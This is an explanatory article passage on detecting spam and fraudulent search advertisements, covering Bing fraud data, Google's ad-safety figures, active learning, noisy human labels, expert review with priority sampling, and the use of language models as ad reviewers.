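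| B | 80% | 88% | 35% | 37% |
| C | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21.0% | 64.0% |

Performance varied a great deal between policies, and the new model still missed 63 per cent of violators under Policy B. The large gain on Policy C is hard to reconcile with an offline test in the same paper. Any model with 64 per cent recall at 99.5 per cent precision must have an area under its precision–recall curve of at least about 0.62, but the offline figure for Policy C is 0.46. The two results presumably come from different samples of advertisers, or from different ways of counting the violators the model missed.

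The most detailed outside study, *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (2017) by DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, analysed two years of records from a competitor, Microsoft's search engine Bing. Three of the four researchers were at the University of California, San Diego, but the fourth worked for Microsoft, which also supplied the data and decided which accounts were fraudulent.

For most of the period, more than a third of each day's new accounts were fraudulent, and near the end more than half were. Bing made 35 per cent of its shutdowns before the account had shown an advertisement, and most of the fraudulent accounts that did start advertising lasted less than eight hours. Each month, fraudulent accounts still received tens of millions of clicks and cost Microsoft more than ten million dollars.

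Some of the disguises were familiar from spam. One advertisement offered "C0ACH" handbags, and others broke up telephone numbers with extra text to get past a ban on them. But the most successful tenth of fraudulent advertisers, who received over 95 per cent of the fraudulent clicks, mostly behaved like honest ones. The most prolific even paid their very large bills. DeBlasio and colleagues concluded that new ways of detecting unusual behaviour would probably bring diminishing returns.

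A policy change had the largest effect the researchers saw. In one quarter, 14 fraudulent advertisers each spent more than $100,000, and 11 of them sold telephone technical support, charging callers hundreds of dollars. Bing then banned advertisements for third-party technical support, and fraudulent spending in that category fell sharply. A classifier can enforce such a ban, but no matter how accurate it is, it can't make up for the lack of one.

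The study counts an advertiser as fraudulent only if Bing eventually shut it down, so it can't measure fraud that Bing never noticed. Some of the accounts Bing did catch had been active for more than three months. DeBlasio and colleagues thought their figures might understate fraudulent activity by a factor of two or more.

Google's current breakdown is also incomplete. In its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, published in April 2026, Google reported blocking or removing more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025 and suspending 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It linked 602 million of the advertisements and 4 million of the accounts to scams. The largest category was "abusing the ad network", with 1.29 billion advertisements, while counterfeit goods accounted for 513,000. The listed categories total about 5.3 billion, so the breakdown omits at least 3 billion blocked or removed advertisements.

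Google's accompanying post, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, credits the company's Gemini models with much of the improvement and says Google caught over 99 per cent of violating advertisements before they ran. In the report itself, this is a share of the 8.3 billion advertisements that Google blocked or removed, so up to 83 million of those may have run first. Both the percentage and the 8.3 billion total exclude advertisements that Google never caught.

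According to PPC Land, the number of suspended accounts rose from 12.7 million in 2023 to 39.2 million in 2024, then fell to 24.9 million. Google attributes the fall to greater precision and says that wrongful suspensions dropped by 80 per cent, but it has not said how many there were. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from suspending fewer honest advertisers and how much from catching fewer dishonest ones.

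According to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026), VAB, a group that promotes television advertising, objected that Google had not reported how long scam advertisements ran or how many people saw them. In autumn 2026, NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* gave some direct evidence of misses, describing advertisements with fake virus warnings and other deceptions. Comparing these thousands of misses with Google's 8.3 billion removals means little, because researchers outside Google can examine only a small part of what it shows.

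## Labels from users, paid raters and experts

In the spam track's basic test, the filter received a label for every message, but a filter saves users no work if they have to label all their mail. Labels for advertisements were also scarce, because Google had to pay people who understood its policies to supply them.

### Letting the filter choose

Earlier active-learning systems selected messages for a person to label from a stored pool, and had to rescore the whole pool each round. In *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, Sculley (2007) instead had the filter decide whether to request a label for each message immediately after classifying it. This adds almost no computation, and users may be more willing to label a message that has just arrived than an old one.

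The filter bases its decision on the message's score, p. A score near zero puts the message close to the boundary between spam and ham, where the filter is most likely to be wrong and a label is most useful. Sculley compared three rules, which use |p|, the size of the score without its sign. For a message that scores 0.5, with typical settings, they work as follows:

- b-sampling requests a label with probability b/(b + |p|). If b is 0.1, this is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent.
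- Logistic margin sampling requests one with probability e^(−γ|p|). If γ is 4, this is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.
- Fixed margin sampling requests one whenever |p| is below a threshold c. If c is 0.8, the filter always requests this label.

The rules differ more for a message that scores 2, well away from the boundary. b-sampling requests a label for one such message in 21 and logistic sampling for about one in 3,000, while fixed margin sampling never does. (Sculley's derivation of the logistic rule would give a probability of one half at a score of zero, but the printed formula gives 1, as the accompanying text requires.)

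With fixed margin sampling, a filter that starts with bad weights could make mistakes with high scores, never request a label for them and so never improve. Sculley described such a filter as "never in doubt, but never correct". This didn't happen in the tests, because linear classifiers that learn in small steps tend to make mistakes with low scores before they make any with high ones.

On the 2005 and 2006 TREC corpora, all three rules beat labelling messages at random, and in some cases they reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the labels. The b-sampling rule usually needed more labels than the other two, probably because it requests some for messages with extreme scores. Requests also became rarer as the filter improved. In one run the filter requested labels for about 3.2 per cent of the mail overall, but for less than 1 per cent by the end under the logistic and fixed rules. Sculley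 imagined an email program that asks its user about one or two messages a day. At a request rate of 1 per cent, that would suit someone who receives 100 to 200 messages a day.

The 2007 spam track tested this approach by allowing each filter at most 1,000 labels for 75,419 messages. Sculley and Wachman used fixed margin sampling in three versions of ROSVM, their approximation to an SVM that needs less computation. They set the threshold at 0.8 and lowered it to 0.2 when fewer than 50 label requests remained. For comparison, they trained the same filters on the first 1,000 messages and on 1,000 random ones.

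| Labels supplied | tftS1F | tftS2F | tftS3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000, chosen by the filter | 0.0413 | 0.0144 | 0.0476 |
| First 1,000 messages | 0.1095 | 0.1105 | 0.1092 |
| 1,000 random messages | 2.9636 | 2.9541 | 2.8670 |
| Every message | 0.0099 | 0.0103 | 0.0093 |

The scores are (1-ROCA)%, so lower is better. With one label for every 75 messages, tftS2F came close to its score with full labels. Sculley and Wachman attribute this result to tftS1F in their text but list it under tftS2F in their table of results.

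The best filter, tftS2F, was the only one to use its whole quota of labels, probably because it retrained only on messages that scored below 0.5 on the correct side, while the others retrained on anything below 0.8. A label for a message that scored 0.6 on the correct side therefore did not change tftS2F, so similar messages kept scoring below 0.8 and triggering more label requests. Sculley and Wachman acknowledged that it is hard to predict how many labels a filter will request at a given threshold.

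Filters with random labels did so badly partly because the labels arrived slowly. After 750 messages, such a filter has seen about ten labels, and its early mistakes count towards the final score. Filters trained on the first 1,000 messages didn't have this problem, so they are a fairer comparison. Choosing which messages to label still cut the error by 56 to 87 per cent compared with them, even though two of the filters that did so used fewer than 1,000 labels.

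### When the labels are wrong

All these tests gave the filter carefully checked labels. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that wrong labels could harm or even break the best filters, including recent TREC winners. Changes to the filters helped with random errors, but errors made by real people remained a difficult problem.

The human labels came from a website called SpamOrHam. It showed visitors random messages from the 2005 TREC corpus and gave them three buttons, for spam, ham and "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006). Cormack and Kołcz later found that the volunteers disagreed with TREC's labels on 6.9 per cent of messages. The volunteers marked about 10 per cent of the ham as spam and about 4 per cent of the spam as ham. They may have made some of these errors because the mail had belonged to staff at the energy company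 Enron, and they couldn't know which newsletters those people had asked for.

Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on the volunteers' labels. ROSVM with C set to 100, which had done very well with correct labels, ranked last, and a version with a much lower C ranked first. (Their paper gives the lower value as 0.1 in one place and 0.5 in another.) The high-C filter misclassified 5.99 per cent of messages and the low-C filter 1.82 per cent, measured against TREC's labels with cut-offs that made errors on spam and ham equally common. Even the four versions of Naive Bayes, the practitioners' method, did better than the high-C filter, misclassifying between 4.14 and 4.84 per cent.

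A high C lets a single message change the weights a great deal. Suppose a user marks a legitimate newsletter as spam by mistake, and the rest of the filter's training gives it a score of −0.9. Training tries to raise that score to +1. The newsletter's influence on the weights is set by a number, α, which can't exceed C. Because ROSVM scales every message's features to the same overall size, the newsletter's α is added directly to its score, so it needs an α of 1.9 to reach +1. A C of 100 allows this, so the newsletter's 4-grams become signs of spam and the filter may block the next issue. A C of 0.1 limits α to 0.1, and the score rises only to −0.8.

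A high value of C, the support vector machine's penalty for training errors, makes the filter fit even rare examples closely. This helped against disguised words, but it also makes the filter fit labelling mistakes, because it cannot distinguish them from rare disguises.

The 2008 study found that an SVM with a low C coped well with random label errors but was only mediocre on human ones. Cormack and Kołcz attributed this to mistakes in the labels used for testing. Against TREC's labels, the low-C filter had a (1-ROCA)% of 0.30, and seven others did better. When they made new test labels by combining the outputs of all the filters, its score fell to 0.041, the best of the 17. As with the German stock tip in the 2007 corpus, a few mislabelled messages can make an accurate filter look much worse on this measure.

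Grading filters against their own combined verdicts is a little circular, and Cormack and Kołcz conceded that the new labels might partly reflect "group think". But they also compared the filters two at a time, on only the messages where the two disagreed. The low-C filter came first whether they settled the disagreements with TREC's labels or with either of two sets of volunteers' labels. This is good evidence for the ranking, but weaker evidence for the exact error rates. Cormack had co-written the 2008 study, so he was partly revising his own earlier conclusion.

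However, a filter with a high C can still do well. ROSVM with C set to 100 came third of 11 filters on a second collection, in which email users had labelled their own messages. The low-C version wasn't tested there, so the comparison between the two versions comes from only one corpus.

Lowering C also can't correct every kind of human error. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* found that mistakes in spam labels depend strongly on a message's content. If most people mark the same shop's newsletter as spam, there may be too few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. This could be a problem for active learning too, if the messages near the filter's boundary are also the hardest for people to judge.

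### Very small filters

Giving a filter very few features is another way to stop it from fitting individual mistakes. In *Going Mini* (2009), Sculley and Cormack tested filters with 2 to 64 features instead of millions. They wanted filters small enough for an email provider to keep a personal one in memory for every user. One type was a decision list, a short series of rules such as "if this 4-gram is present, mark the message as spam; otherwise go to the next rule".

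For two of the three collections, they bought labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each label cost one cent plus half a cent in commission and took 16 seconds on average, so 10,000 labels cost about $150. They also asked raters to choose a category for each spam message, partly to make it harder for raters to cheat by running an existing filter.

| Collection | Source of labels | Labels wrong |
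|---|---|---|
| TREC 2005 | SpamOrHam volunteers | 4% |
| TREC 2007 | Mechanical Turk, raters with 98% prior approval | 5% |
| CEAS 2008 | Mechanical Turk, raters with 95% prior approval | 16% |

The stricter approval requirement cost nothing extra and may explain some of the difference between the last two rows, but the 2008 messages may also have been harder to judge.

On the 2005 and 2008 collections, several types of small filter beat a linear SVM that used every feature with these labels. The SVM's C was only 0.05, so a high C didn't cause its poor result. Logistic regression, another linear method, still did slightly better than the small filters when it used all the features. The small filters' advantage over the SVM depended on the label errors, since both full-size models were far more accurate than the small filters with correct labels on the 2007 mail.

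Sculley and Cormack then added the output of SpamAssassin, a general spam filter, as one more input. On the 2005 and 2008 collections, the best combinations matched logistic regression with all the features. A provider could therefore run one large filter for everybody and store only a few dozen weights for each user.

### Expert reviewers at Google

Cheap labels did not work for advertisements. Sculley and colleagues tried crowd-sourced raters at Google and found the quality too low for production use. They gave no error rate, but noted that people without training often can't tell a bad advertisement from an honest one. Dishonest advertisers could also join an open crowd and supply false labels. Google therefore paid specially trained experts, whose labels served five purposes:

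- deciding cases that were too difficult for the models
- training the models and keeping them current
- finding new kinds of abuse early
- checking the advertisements that the most people saw
- estimating precision and recall without bias

These purposes require labels for different advertisements. A model learns most from a doubtful advertisement, but it may have been shown only 50 times. A random sample would give unbiased estimates, but nearly all the advertisements in it would be honest. The team tried to combine the purposes into a single usefulness score but couldn't work out how to weight them.

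Sculley and his colleagues divided advertisements by language and then into new ones, recently blocked ones and all others that were running. Within each group, a model that combined the scores of all the other models estimated the probability that each advertisement was bad. The team sorted the advertisements into bins by this probability and decided how many to review from each. The middle bins supplied useful training examples. The high-probability bins of unblocked advertisements supplied advertisements that were probably bad but that the system had missed. Taking some from every bin let the team estimate the quality of the whole system.

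They still had to choose advertisements within a bin, where a few typically account for most of the impressions (times an advertisement is shown). Suppose a bin holds four advertisements and an expert has time to review two. Priority sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each advertisement, divides the advertisement's impressions by that number to get its priority, and keeps the two with the highest priorities.

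| Impressions | Random draw | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 | Kept, counts as 10,000 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 2,000 | Kept, counts as 500 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 400 | Left out |
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | Left out, sets the threshold |

The highest priority among those left out, 500, becomes the threshold. Each advertisement in the sample counts for its own number of impressions or the threshold, whichever is larger. The estimated total is 10,500, close to the true total of 10,750. If the expert finds that only the second advertisement is bad, the estimated number of bad impressions in the bin is 500.

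Raising 400 to 500 compensates for the times when the sample would miss that advertisement. With the other three draws unchanged, the advertisement gets into the sample whenever its own draw is below 0.8. It counts as 500 in 80 per cent of samples and as 0 in the rest, which averages to 400. Choosing two of the four uniformly at random and doubling their total would also be right on average, but individual estimates would be much worse. The middle two would give 1,400, and the top two would give 20,800.

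Sculley and colleagues reported that this system increased the "effective impact" of their experts by 50 per cent, compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose. They didn't define effective impact, so the figure is hard to interpret, but it makes sense that using one label for several purposes would save work. The system also produced unbiased measurements about ten times sooner at no extra cost.

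### Search, rules and checks on raters

When experts noticed a new kind of abuse, Google could often use active learning to train a model from a few dozen labels. Active learning works poorly when the abuse is so rare that the model never finds a first example. Google therefore gave its experts a tool to search for examples by combining keywords with filters on the features that the models used. For instance, an expert who suspected a new billing scam might search for "free trial" among accounts opened that week.

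Experts could also write rules by hand. Sculley and colleagues, who came from machine learning, were surprised that some of these rules had extremely high precision. Rules accounted for less than 4 per cent of the system's impact, but experts could use them to respond to a new attack within minutes of discovering it. A rule doesn't adapt when sellers change tactics, so the system monitored the rules and removed any that stopped working.

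Google also had to measure how often its raters were wrong, because it judged everything else against their labels. Cormack and Kołcz gave the example of a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, which might appear to be 5.5 to 6.5 per cent if 6 per cent of the test labels are wrong. At Google, more senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of each rater's decisions, and a separate group of senior experts checked the results.

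Experts may still judge differently from ordinary users, so Google also ran large surveys that resembled crowd-sourcing. Sculley and colleagues reported that the overall results agreed strongly with expert opinion. This is compatible with their rejection of crowd-sourced labels, because individual errors can cancel out in an average but still make single decisions unreliable. They did not publish the level of agreement or the raters' error rates.

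Sculley and his colleagues also argued that human review makes the system harder to reverse-engineer. A dishonest seller can submit many slightly different advertisements and infer the model's decision boundary from which ones are accepted. If people decide the borderline cases, some of the decisions the seller sees don't come from the model. The argument is plausible but untested, and human review offers no protection where decisions are automatic, so a seller could still learn which advertisements the system allows without review. Google could have tested the claim by having a team probe the system with and without human reviewers.

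### Language models as reviewers

Large language models now do some of this reviewing. In the system that Qiao and colleagues built to find sexual content in Google's image advertisements, policy experts wrote questions such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" They tested different wordings on a small labelled set and kept the best. Engineers then used labelled examples to train a short sequence of numbers that is given to the model along with the question to make correct answers more likely.

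This preparation happens once for each policy, so an expert's work can apply to far more advertisements than one person could review. Copying the model's labels to near-duplicate images doubled the number of advertisements marked as violations. Qiao and colleagues said the system helped remove more than 15 per cent of the violating impressions among image advertisements under that policy. But if the model wrongly labels a widely used image, copying that label could block many legitimate advertisements.

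Later work at Google further reduced the need for labelled examples. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), uses descriptions of banned images written by experts and language models. A program converts images and descriptions into comparable lists of numbers and looks for close matches. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, also by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and gives them to a language model along with the new advertisement. The paper reports that this system could enforce a policy against a new pattern of abuse within days. A hand-written rule took only minutes in 2011, but a language model can recognise variations that the rule's writer didn't anticipate.

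Meta has reported a similar reduction in the number of labels needed. According to PPC Land, Meta's researchers trained language models for three moderation tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Training this way on a few hundred labelled examples often worked as well as or better than ordinary training on tens of thousands. With so few examples, a company could have experts check every one. Testing the finished model still takes more labels, because distinguishing 99 per cent precision from 98 per cent takes roughly a thousand checked decisions.

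According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, its AI is modelled on human reviewers' decisions, and trained staff handle the cases that need more context. Their decisions become new training data, an arrangement close to that of 2011. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* adds that language models also support and check human decisions. If the checking model learned from the same reviewers, it may share their mistakes, so re-rating by independent experts is still useful.

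Google says that its Gemini language models helped it act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. It also says that by the end of 2025 it was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a common text format. Neither figure measures how often the decisions were right.

In atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026), a developer describes reporting a YouTube advertisement that imitated an iPhone's "Storage Full" alert. Google cleared the advertisement twice, but when the developer asked Gemini about it, Gemini identified it as deceptive within seconds. This is a single case, and a model that flags one bad advertisement might also flag many honest ones.

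Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, reports a larger test in which researchers ran 188,000 advertisements through Gemma, Google's freely downloadable model, and found thousands of problem advertisements that had passed Google's moderation. This may be the same study that NYU Tandon described. The result suggests that even a freely available model can find some of what Google misses, though the researchers could look for problems after the advertisements had run, while Google has to decide quickly and avoid blocking honest advertisers.
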